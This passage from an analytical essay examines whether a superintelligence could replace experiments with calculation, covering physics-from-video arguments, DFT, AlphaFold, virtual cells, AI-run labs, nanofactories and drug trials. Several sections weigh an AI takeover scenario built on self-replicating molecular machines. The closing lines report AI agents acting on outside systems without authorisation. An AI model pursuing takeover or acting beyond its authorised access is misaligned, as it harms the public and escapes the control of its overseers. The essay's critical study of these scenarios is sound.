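Physicists have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, which would unite Einstein's theory with quantum physics, but no experiment has shown which is right. AI can now help produce more. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal developed with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), he claims finite answers to calculations that normally give infinities, and recovers Einstein's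 equations at low energies. Reactions were mixed, and the critic Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the mathematics is sound, nobody has yet confirmed that the theory describes our universe.

### What else a real image contains

The best defence of Yudkowsky's claim is that a frame contains much more than the position of an apple. Light from the sun or a lamp gives the apple its colours and shadows. Its skin is the product of chemistry and evolution, and the grain in a dim image comes partly from light arriving in separate photons. Yudkowsky imagines a reasoner with infinite computing power that simulates every universe with simple laws and looks for those containing an earth where someone could have made the same observations. It could learn from any correlation with the data, however slight.

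This could matter even though the apple falls the same way under both theories. If universes with Einstein's gravity produced orchards and webcams more often than universes with Newton's, the existence of the video would be evidence for Einstein's theory. In the formula above, the video's probability would be higher under relativity. Nobody knows how to calculate how much higher, or whether the difference would outweigh the theory's extra length.

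titotal replies that each of these clues depends on something else the superintelligence doesn't know. The shape of the grass depends on its stiffness, weight and internal structure. The spectrum of a glowing object depends on its temperature, and the superintelligence has no idea what temperature is. He is right that no single clue would be enough, but a good reasoner would try to fit all of them at once, and each could reduce the uncertainty about the others. A webcam makes this harder, because it reduces the whole spectrum of light at each point to three numbers.

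His point about computer graphics is harder to answer. A program that draws an apple may be far shorter than one that simulates a universe and then finds the apple in it. The universe would be the better hypothesis only if the frames contained a lot of detail that the drawing program couldn't explain, and three almost identical frames may not contain enough.

Unlimited computation would let a reasoner use every clue in the data, but it wouldn't add new ones. No real machine has unlimited computation, and Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its sensory data efficiently.

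### Programs that found laws in data

Programs have been finding laws in data for decades, though from much more helpful data than a webcam's. BACON, Eureqa and SINDy search for a formula that fits a set of measurements, a method called symbolic regression. In 2009 a program at Cornell University found the conservation of momentum and Newton's second law in data from a swinging pendulum, according to BBC Science Focus. In 2018 researchers at MIT showed an "AI physicist" a ball bouncing in several simulated worlds, and it worked out the laws of each. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark later generated data from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics textbook, and their program recovered all 100 equations from the data, Deccan Herald reported.

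These programs succeeded because the law had a visible effect on the data. Udrescu and Tegmark had even used the formulas to create their test data. BBC Science Focus suggests that a program could find *E* = *mc*² from a simulated world in which objects visibly gain mass with speed. An ordinary video of an apple has no comparable sign of relativity.

Finding a formula is also easier than finding the principle behind it. Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits, and Newton later explained them. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, list AI systems that have made new predictions and found new equations, but put a question mark where they would list an AI that invented a new mathematical framework for physics. They think this is partly because of what people have chosen to build. Predictors such as GraphCast learn from huge datasets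 and produce no explicit laws, whereas great changes in physics have often begun when data was scarce or physicists misunderstood it.

### The Einstein test

Any AI that people are likely to build can read what earlier scientists wrote, so it won't have to start from three frames. *El test de Einstein* (El País, 2026) reports that Hassabis proposed a more realistic test at a conference in New Delhi, which is to train an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He expects a system to pass within the next decade. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had suggested a similar test in March 2025, using a recent discovery that a model couldn't yet know about.

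Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks today's language models could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but couldn't come up with the assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. AI models learn by correcting their errors, and Newton's theory left few to correct. Only Mercury's orbit was known to differ slightly from its predictions, and astronomers had explained that with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy expects that an AI would have done the same.

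But physicists in 1911 also had a conflict between theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity nothing can travel faster than light. An AI that checked theories against each other could have noticed the problem without new data. Einstein had already published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent, so an AI with a 1911 library would start with a good part of his work.

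Several groups have begun training the models needed for such a test, using only old texts. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Cutoff | Training text | A discovery it could be tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 22 billion tokens | Quantum theory |
| GPT-1905 | before 1905 | about 40 billion | Special relativity |
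| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | General relativity |
| talkie | end of 1930 | 260 billion | Turing's theory of computing (1936) |

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the experiment that comes closest to Hassabis's test. The developers gave one version of the first model evidence that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay, and trained it to work out why the old theories failed. It scored 0.58 on their physics evaluation, and they say a later version does better. But people who already knew the answers chose the evidence, and knowing which observations matter is a large part of a discovery. *GPT-1905* is very small by current standards, with 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

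*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model whose training cutoff is early enough to test whether it could derive general relativity. The paper includes a set of 2,344 historical events for checking whether the model keeps to that cutoff. It reports reasonable language understanding, which is far from the ability to produce a new theory of gravity.

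A model that discovers something must also be able to write it down, and this is a weak point. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the correct answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

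#### Leaks from the future

A collection of old texts can also contain modern information. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, filtered their training texts for anachronisms, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws still got into an earlier version of talkie. The current version also contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. This can happen because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. A single footnote about Einstein could spoil the whole test. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which was another way for modern information to reach it.

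In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn known discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask a modern model to solve them. This avoids training a model on old books, but the modern model may still recognise a familiar idea described in different words.

### How much data people and machines need

Machines still need far more text than people do. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day has encountered about 150 million by the age of twenty. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, which is roughly 200 billion words, or about 1,300 times as many. People are therefore far more sample-efficient with language, meaning that they need much less data to reach a given level of performance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people also see and touch things and evolution has prepared their brains to learn. Talkie's training text also covers far more subjects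 than any person has read about.

Poor data explains part of the difference. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine-read scans of old books reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

A model that has finished its main training can learn some things from a handful of examples. Talkie, a model that had never read about digital computers, sometimes wrote correct new Python programs after seeing a few examples. Its best result was a program that decoded a simple cipher. It had seen the encoding program and only had to change a plus sign to a minus. All its correct answers were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and it had 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on the web did far better, but they had already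 seen a lot of code.

Hector Zenil and his colleagues have a test closer to Solomonoff's ideal. They ask language models to find patterns in short sequences and continue them, and use a theory of randomness to determine what a perfect system could predict. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reported in June that some newer models did worse than older ones. So progress on other benchmarks doesn't always mean that a model learns more from a few observations.

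### Taking clues away

The arithmetic settles whether the apple's motion could favour relativity over Newton, but not how few frames a superintelligence would need when a law does have a visible effect. To study that, researchers could simulate worlds with invented laws of gravity, film objects falling in them and give an AI only the raw video. They would count the frames it needed before it ranked the true law above simpler rivals and correctly predicted a new scene. The laws would have to be invented because modern AIs are trained on text about Newton's and Einstein's laws.

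For the Einstein test, outside experts would have to check the training texts for leaks and fix the grading rules in advance. The AI would have to choose its own problem, write down a complete theory and calculate the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the shift of Mercury's orbit without adjusting anything to fit. If it succeeded, researchers could repeat the test with some of the evidence removed, perhaps leaving out the observations of Mercury, then Einstein's early papers, then the Michelson-Morley experiment, to see when the AI could no longer find the theory.

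## Can calculation replace experiment?

An AI that can read the internet can look up the laws of physics instead of working them out from three frames of video. Physicists already have the equations for the atoms and electrons that make up ordinary matter. If a superintelligence could solve those equations for any molecule, cell or human body, it could test a drug or a machine on a computer and would hardly need a laboratory. The main obstacle is the amount of calculation this would take.

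### The cost of an exact answer

The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules. Electrons repel one another, so a computer can't solve the equation for each electron separately. It has to store a number for every possible combination of their positions. Suppose it divides space into a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, which makes 1,000 points. One electron needs 1,000 numbers, two need a million, and *N* electrons need

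1,000^*N*.

Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms, so a full description of one pair would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Electrons are identical, which makes many of the combinations redundant, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of electrons, and even a small protein has thousands.

Chemists therefore approximate. Their standard method, density functional theory (DFT), replaces all those combinations with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. On the same grid, that takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. In principle the density determines a material's lowest energy exactly. But nobody knows the exact formula for the part of that energy that depends on how electrons avoid each other, so chemists estimate it.

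DFT usually gets the distances between atoms right to within a percent or two. It is much less accurate for the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. The simplest version of DFT gives silicon a band gap of about 0.5 electronvolts, less than half the measured value. A method called GW comes much closer, though it can still be wrong by about 10 percent for a material as simple as zinc oxide. GW also takes far more computation, which typically grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the cube in simple DFT. For 100 electrons, the table uses assumed times of one minute with DFT and 100 minutes with GW.

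| Electrons | Simple DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Small errors in energy can ruin a prediction of how fast a chemical reaction will go, because the speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier the molecules have to cross. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted speed about fiftyfold, and errors of that size are common in DFT. Even a perfect calculation would describe only the material specified in its input. A real block of silicon contains impurities, and somebody has to measure them to find out what they are.

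*“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023), by titotal, the computational physicist who examined Yudkowsky's apple, concludes that theory will not make experiments unnecessary. *Can AI Solve Science?*, by the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, argues more generally that natural systems in effect carry out computations, and that no AI can always find a shortcut to the result. But Wolfram doesn't claim that there are never shortcuts, and science depends on finding them.

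### Good enough to design with

Useful design often needs only a rough prediction that is right more often than chance. Engineers design bridges without calculating electron positions, and enzymes evolved without any calculation.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 candidate materials would make a good battery. A chemist who tested them at random would need about 100 tests to find each good one. Now suppose a rough calculation keeps 90 percent of the good materials and discards 90 percent of the bad ones. That leaves 90 good materials among 1,080, so the chemist finds one in about 12 tests. A second calculation of the same quality, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, reduces that to about two. Together, two mediocre calculations replace about 98 percent of the laboratory tests, but the chemist still has to run the rest. The calculations would help much less if both made the same mistakes.

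The approximations are also improving. Neural networks trained on DFT results can reproduce them far more quickly, though they inherit DFT's errors. To avoid those errors, Microsoft researchers trained a network called Skala on more accurate calculations for small molecules, and in 2025 they reported errors of around 0.04 electronvolts in the energy that holds such molecules together. Nobody knows how far this approach can go. No law rules out a fast and accurate method for the materials that matter, though titotal is right that none guarantees one for every material.

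A quantum computer could store the electrons' combined state directly. Ten quantum bits can represent 1,024 positions, so the 28 electrons in the salt example would need about 280 quantum bits instead of 10⁸⁴ ordinary numbers. The quantum bits would have to be almost free of errors, and each reliable one requires many physical quantum bits. Theorists also expect that some molecules and materials would be too hard for even a perfect quantum computer.

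### When a computer can check the answer

AI has improved fastest on problems whose answers a computer can check. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers a program can verify. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the problems in between and cut their number from 50 to 43, but these changes can't explain most of a rise that large.

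*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) says that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without touching the physical world, while progress in biology depends on experiments that take time and money. If a check takes one second, an AI can make 31 million in a year, each building on the last. If it takes 20 hours, as in the experiment OpenAI describes, the AI can make 438. A large laboratory can run thousands of tests side by side, but it still gets only 438 chances a year to learn from one round of results before choosing the next tests.

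Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore poor evidence about how soon AI will cure a disease. But it shows that AI systems can improve very quickly once they have a reliable way to check their work, and biologists have provided such a check for at least one important problem.

### The measurements behind AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For decades researchers worked out these shapes one at a time, mostly by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and a single structure could take months or years. Since 1971 they have collected the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind said in 2020 that it had trained AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein structures, on about 170,000 structures from the archive. The program also used large databases of protein sequences from many species, which contain clues to a protein's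 shape because parts that touch tend to evolve together.

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and says he hears this less since AlphaFold 2. He has a point, because AlphaFold 2 learned patterns that let it predict protein structures without solving the Schrödinger equation for thousands of electrons, so the computing power needed for an exact simulation didn't matter.

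But AlphaFold learned those patterns from half a century of laboratory work. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, over 1,000 for every measured structure in the training data. This shows what calculation can do for biology when the right measurements exist. However, a protein's shape reveals only part of what the protein does in a cell, and biologists have no comparable archive of how cells respond to every possible change.

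### Virtual cells

Several groups are trying to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts what a living cell will do. In one standard test, researchers switch a gene on or off in real cells (a gene perturbation), measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes, and check how well a model predicts those changes.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well seven deep-learning models predict the effects of changing gene activity. The data came from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. All seven had larger errors than a simple method that adds the separate effects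 of the two genes. If raising gene A increases a third gene's activity by 2 units and raising gene B increases it by 3, the simple method predicts that raising both will increase it by 5.

Addition can't find cases where two genes together have a surprising effect, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested separately whether the models could. None of the models found such cases better than a method that always predicts no change. For single genes the models hadn't trained on, none consistently beat the average of the training data or a simple linear model.

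Other researchers got similar results that year. A Pfizer study, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), found that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as the established models on ten datasets. LaPierre reports in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* that his simple regression came 38th among more than 1,200 entries in that competition. He adds that the scoring was so flawed that one of the leading entries was openly called "Leaderboard Hacker".

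The dispute now centres on how to score predictions. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* compares 13 scoring methods on 14 datasets and concludes that the usual methods often can't distinguish good predictions from bad ones. With better methods, deep learning beats the averages and the linear models, and sometimes beats addition. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, treats the question as undecided.

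The results from 2026 are still mixed. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with three simple baselines, and the more complex models didn't consistently do better. For new pairs of familiar genes, every model identified fewer than ten of the 50 most affected genes on average. For new drugs, two of the methods predicted the direction of a change correctly about 81 percent of the time, but the predicted changes were less than 30 percent as large as the real ones. *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* (Alwani and Wang) reports the opposite error, predicting changes that are too large, in four models proposed as substitutes for laboratory screens.

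*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, October 2026) described another flaw in the scoring. Many models predict one average cell. The scoring software copies that prediction to match the number of real cells, then treats the copies as independent evidence. The paper calculated that comparing 100 copies with 100 control cells makes a result look about 7.6 times stronger than it should on the statistical test's scale. When the scoring allowed for this flaw, the best of eight methods was a random forest, an older and fairly simple technique, rather than a large neural network or a linear model. The random forest used a database in which biologists record what each gene does.

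None of these models is anywhere near a superintelligence, so the tests don't show what a superintelligence could predict. They do suggest what kind of data is missing. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that models gained little from training on data from millions of undisturbed cells. A linear model trained on data from disturbed cells of a different type consistently did best. If that pattern holds, progress will depend heavily on how many cells researchers disturb and measure.

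### Laboratories run by AI

An AI can also run the experiments itself if the laboratory is automated. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a language model from 2025, to a robotic laboratory in Boston. GPT-5's task was to reduce the cost of making a fluorescent protein in a mixture of cell contents rather than in living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch.

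Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the lab tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. (OpenAI puts the number at more than 36,000.) The cost per gram of protein fell 40 percent, from the previous record of $698 to $422. The best mixture cost about 23 percent less per litre and produced 27 percent more protein. It used less DNA and less cell extract, which together had made up over 90 percent of the cost.

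People contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Early results varied so much between identical mixtures that staff had to change how they prepared some of the ingredients. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, then gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but so much had changed at once that it's impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. The researchers took the old record from another team's published figures. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers only one protein and one production system.

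GPT-5 showed some understanding of the chemistry. Before it saw the paper, it suggested several ingredients that had been critical to the previous record. But the 40 percent saving took nearly 30,000 mixtures, which is closer to a very large search than to a few brilliant experiments.

An automated laboratory can also misjudge what it has made. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. DFT calculations had helped choose the targets. The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and argued in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

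Their main objection was about how the atoms were arranged. The calculations had predicted crystals in which each element has its own fixed place. In many real crystals, two elements share the same places at random, and the critics thought that about two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known materials of this kind. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, but accepted that a person could analyse some of the data better. The robots had mixed and heated real powders, and the dispute was about what they had made. An approximate calculation partly determined what the software looked for, and the same approximation made the software's mistakes harder to notice.

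### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky's AI takeover scenario depends on molecular machines that build copies of themselves. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed a molecular-scale factory in which tiny arms would join reactive molecules at precise positions. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn natural gas or propane into products with every atom in its intended place.

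Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought this was impossible. He argued that the arms, being made of atoms, would be too thick to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them. In a passage from his 2003 exchange with Drexler, quoted in *grey goo is unlikely*, he argued that controlling the atoms would require "something very much like an enzyme". He thought such a machine would need water, as living cells do, and so couldn't build most of the materials Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. He said his machines would guide whole molecules into place, and that enzymes show this is possible.

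Both men were arguing from theory. titotal describes how the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, tried to settle the question with diamond. The group wanted a tool tip that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go. In one set of simulations, a tip containing germanium failed four times out of five because the carbon came off the surface when the tool withdrew. In a later, more advanced simulation, the tip succeeded every time. titotal doubts the later result because the carbon would have to end up in the higher-energy state every time.

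Only an experiment could show which simulation was right, and nobody managed to do one. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. Without clear images, they couldn't have known whether they had placed an atom. They moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration had hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030, but it seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

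titotal estimates that at the 2023 rate of research, nanofactories of this kind are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that human progress is the wrong comparison. He asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, with a nation of people working for them. The two men agree on more than one might expect:

| | Kokotajlo | titotal |
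|---|---|---|
| A diamond-like nanofactory is possible in principle | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible | about 95% | over 95% |
| The likely bottleneck | Experimental data or computing power | Experiments |
| Time to build an automated laboratory | Perhaps under a year, at most a few | Probably more than a few years |

Kokotajlo gives the superintelligences about a 50 percent chance of succeeding but admits he has no real basis for the number. Neither man thinks a shortage of clever ideas would be the main problem.

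Living cells show that self-replicating molecular machinery can exist, and researchers have folded DNA into boxes and used a DNA device against tumours in mice. A superintelligence would probably start with biological molecules, as Yudkowsky's plan does. The least plausible part of his plan is that everything works on the first attempt. Suppose a machine needs 50 new parts and each has a 90 percent chance of working as calculated. All 50 would work in about one attempt in 200. A builder who could test each part separately, and replace the ones that failed, would need about 56 tests on average. It is therefore much more plausible that a superintelligence would build the machine through repeated laboratory tests than by sending a single email to a company that makes proteins.

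### Curing disease

Better predictions would help much more at some stages of drug development than at others.

| Stage | What better prediction could save | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Work on weak or toxic candidates | Cells and animals have to grow; a standard cancer study in rats lasts two years |
| Phase 1: usually 20 to 100 people | Tests of doses that are too low or too high | Doctors watch for side effects before raising the dose |
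| Phase 2: up to several hundred patients | Trials of drugs that don't work | The disease has to respond |
| Phase 3: usually 300 to 3,000 patients | Patients the drug was never likely to help | Enough recoveries, relapses, infections or deaths have to occur |
| Approval and production | Preparing and checking documents | Inspections, manufacture and delivery |

The US Food and Drug Administration estimates that about 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass phase 3. About 16 drugs therefore enter human trials for each one that succeeds. An AI that could predict every failure would save the time and money spent on the other 15. But the successful drug would still have to go through trials, unless regulators trusted the AI enough to waive some of them.

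Moderna's COVID vaccine shows how little of the development time can go to design. Moderna and US government researchers settled on the vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. They were this fast partly because other researchers had spent years measuring the proteins of related viruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published, so a perfect designer could have saved at most two of those days.

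Most of the rest went on manufacturing and trials. In the final trial, researchers gave 30,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo, then waited for some of them to catch COVID. Of the 196 who did, 185 had received the placebo. No calculation could have made them catch it sooner. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have been faster, but whether to do that is an ethical decision, not a matter of intelligence.

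How long a trial must last depends on the disease. An antibiotic can clear an infection within days, while the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab followed patients for 18 months. Testing a treatment that prevents a disease of old age could take decades without the kind of biomarker Amodei hopes for. Researchers can look for one in existing blood samples and medical records, and a superintelligence might save more time by finding it than by doing anything else in medicine.

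### Fewer, better experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such arguments that a better mind would choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Suppose, for example, that one of 1,000 possible explanations is true. Testing them one by one would take about 500 tests on average, but someone who could always find a test that rules out half of the remaining explanations would need only ten.

Protein design offers evidence that calculation can replace some experiments. In 2023 Joseph Watson, David Baker and colleagues reported that 19 percent of the binding proteins they designed with a program called RFdiffusion worked in the laboratory, about a hundred times the success rate of their earlier method. A laboratory would need to test about 15 designs at the new rate, or nearly 1,600 at the old one, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. Better software replaced about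 99 percent of the tests, but it may have saved much less time, because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once.

The guessing game also assumes that a suitable test exists and always gives the right answer. A yes-or-no test that is right only three quarters of the time provides less than a fifth as much information, so narrowing 1,000 explanations to one would take at least 50 such tests on average. Biological measurements are often this unreliable. In the first round of the OpenAI experiment, GPT-5's early notes recorded variation of more than 40 percent between identical mixtures, and typical variation was still 17 percent after staff changed some ingredients. An intelligent experimenter would look for the cause, as the staff did, but would need more time in the laboratory to find it.

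Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do, but that doesn't mean it would need almost none. As Luuk emphasises, even an agent that always chose the best experiment would have to wait for the result. A takeover plan that needs ten rounds of tests in a chemistry laboratory might take weeks, while a cure that needs three rounds in patients might take years.

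### Counting the experiments

Researchers could measure how many experiments intelligence replaces by giving the same task to a series of increasingly capable AI systems. The protein mixture would be a good choice. Each system would start with the same ingredients, equipment and background reading, and nobody would improve the process halfway through. The researchers would count the rounds and mixtures each system needed to reach $422 per gram, and would give the same task to an ordinary search program and a team of human experts for comparison. A fall in the number of mixtures from 30,000 to 300 and then to 30 would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, while levelling off in the thousands would be strong evidence for titotal and Kelly's.

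Virtual cells need a test that nobody can win by exploiting the scoring. A laboratory could disturb several hundred genes in a type of cell that no model has trained on, run the whole experiment twice, and keep the results secret until every team has submitted its predictions. If a model predicted the first set of results as well as the second set did, researchers could skip that kind of experiment.

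For molecular machines, the obvious first test is the step that the Nanofactory Collaboration couldn't complete. An AI would predict how often a particular tool would leave two carbon atoms on a surface, and an experimental team would then try it a few hundred times. A correct prediction would show that the AI's calculations can be trusted for at least one reaction of the kind a nanofactory would need, though not that a nanofactory is possible. In medicine, a useful measure is the share of AI-selected drugs that pass phase 2, where most failures now occur. If that share rose from a third to nearly all, regulators would have a reason to ask which trials they could safely shorten.

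## What sensors and physical reach would it have?

Any experiment that calculation can't replace needs instruments to take measurements and machines or people to do the work. People often confuse two claims under the name "embodiment". One is that a mind needs a body to be intelligent at all. The other is that any mind, however it became intelligent, needs instruments to find things out and some physical means to act.

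### Does a mind need a body?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people understand a situation mostly through skills they can't state as rules, and that they get these skills from living in a body with needs. Someone who knows what a chair is also knows how to sit on one, and Dreyfus doubted that any list of facts about chairs could replace that skill. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view. Around 1990 he was building insect-like robots at MIT that reacted directly to their sensors, and he argued that AI research should start with such robots because abstract thought has to grow out of perception and movement.

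According to Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Alan Turing thought in 1948 that the sure way to build an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a man with machinery and let it "roam the countryside". Turing decided this was too hard with the technology of his day and proposed working instead on a brain with almost no body. He listed games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as suitable subjects, though he worried that learning languages seemed to depend too much on having senses and moving about.

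Language models have since learned languages from text alone. Brooks concedes that they worked far better than anything before them, without the grounding in real-world experience that everybody had expected them to need. Systems without bodies write software and prove theorems, so it is hard to argue that intelligence requires a body.

Dreyfus's supporters can still point out that people with bodies wrote the text the models were trained on, so the models' grounding may come from us. A superintelligence could get its grounding the same way, along with the rest of human culture, except for what nobody has written down or recorded, most importantly the sense of touch.

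### A pendulum and a camera

A mind needs instruments no matter how it learns. In Laplace's urn example, nobody can improve on a probability of one third until somebody looks inside an urn.

In *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, the pseudonymous physician chaotropy tried to measure how much of a forecast depends on the instrument and how much on the forecaster. Researchers at IBM had filmed a double pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of another rod and moves chaotically. The physician fitted the equations of motion to sixteen of the recordings and used the fitted equations to predict the other five. The predictions typically stayed close to the real pendulum for 0.91 seconds, compared with 0.50 seconds for those of a small neural network.

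The equations were then run from two starting positions too similar for the camera to tell apart, and the two predictions stayed close for 1.40 seconds. Perfect equations would therefore have extended the accurate prediction by about half a second. A camera ten times as precise would have raised the limit to about 2.5 seconds.

chaotropy thinks the 1.40-second limit should apply to any forecaster who uses this camera, but that goes too far. Each prediction started from the pendulum's measured state at a single instant. A better forecaster could also use the earlier frames to work out the starting position more exactly. If the camera's errors are random, combining 100 frames could make them about ten times smaller, and this camera takes 100 frames in a quarter of a second. Intelligence can make up for some of an instrument's imprecision, as long as the instrument was pointing at the right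 thing.

chaotropy concludes that AI will do much less for science than people expect until it can measure the world in real time and run its own experiments. But an AI doesn't need a robot body for that. The European weather centre receives about 800 million observations a day from instruments all over the world, and any system with access to them has fresh measurements.

### What existing sensors record

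A superintelligence would begin with an enormous number of sensors that people have already installed.

| Source | What it can resolve | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial imaging satellites | Objects about 30 centimetres wide | Anything indoors, and whatever happens between passes |
| Street, phone and car cameras | Faces and number plates nearby | Weight, stiffness, smell and anything out of view |
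| Phones and electricity meters | Position to within a few metres, power use every half-hour | Why anybody did what they did |
| Brain scanners (functional MRI) | Blood flow in cubes 2 to 3 millimetres wide | Single neurons, of which each cube holds hundreds of thousands |
| Electron microscopes | Single atoms | Most living processes, because samples usually sit frozen or dried in a vacuum |
| Gene-activity measurements in single cells | Thousands of genes at once | What the same cell does next, because the usual method destroys it |

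Physics sets some of these limits. The finest detail that a telescope can see from a distance *h* is about

1.22 × λ*h*/*D*,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and *D* is the width of the mirror. To make out details one centimetre wide in green light from 500 kilometres up, a satellite would need a mirror about 34 metres across, more than five times as wide as the one on the James Webb Space Telescope. Clever processing can sharpen an image a little, but it won't turn today's satellites into number-plate readers.

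Other limits exist only because people haven't thought to look for certain clues. In 2014 researchers at MIT recovered speech from silent high-speed video of a crisp packet behind soundproof glass, because the sound had made the packet vibrate slightly. Old recordings probably contain many clues of this kind that a superintelligence could find.

It would also have to get access to the recordings. Most security footage is private, and many systems overwrite it within weeks. The research firm IHS Markit forecast in 2019 that the world would have a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021. Amodei's million copies, each running at ten times human speed, could watch ten million of them, or 1 percent, so simpler software would have to pick out the footage worth watching.

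Large parts of the world have almost no sensors. About 4,000 robotic floats measure the temperature and saltiness of the upper ocean, or one for every 90,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Portugal. Each float usually takes a full set of measurements once every ten days. A superintelligence couldn't learn what happened between two floats last March by sending more floats now.

### Machines it could control

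Software already runs pumps, power lines, factories and vehicles, so anyone who controls the software has some control over the equipment. AI agents acted on outside computer systems without authorisation in 2026, so a system may use more than its owners connect it to.

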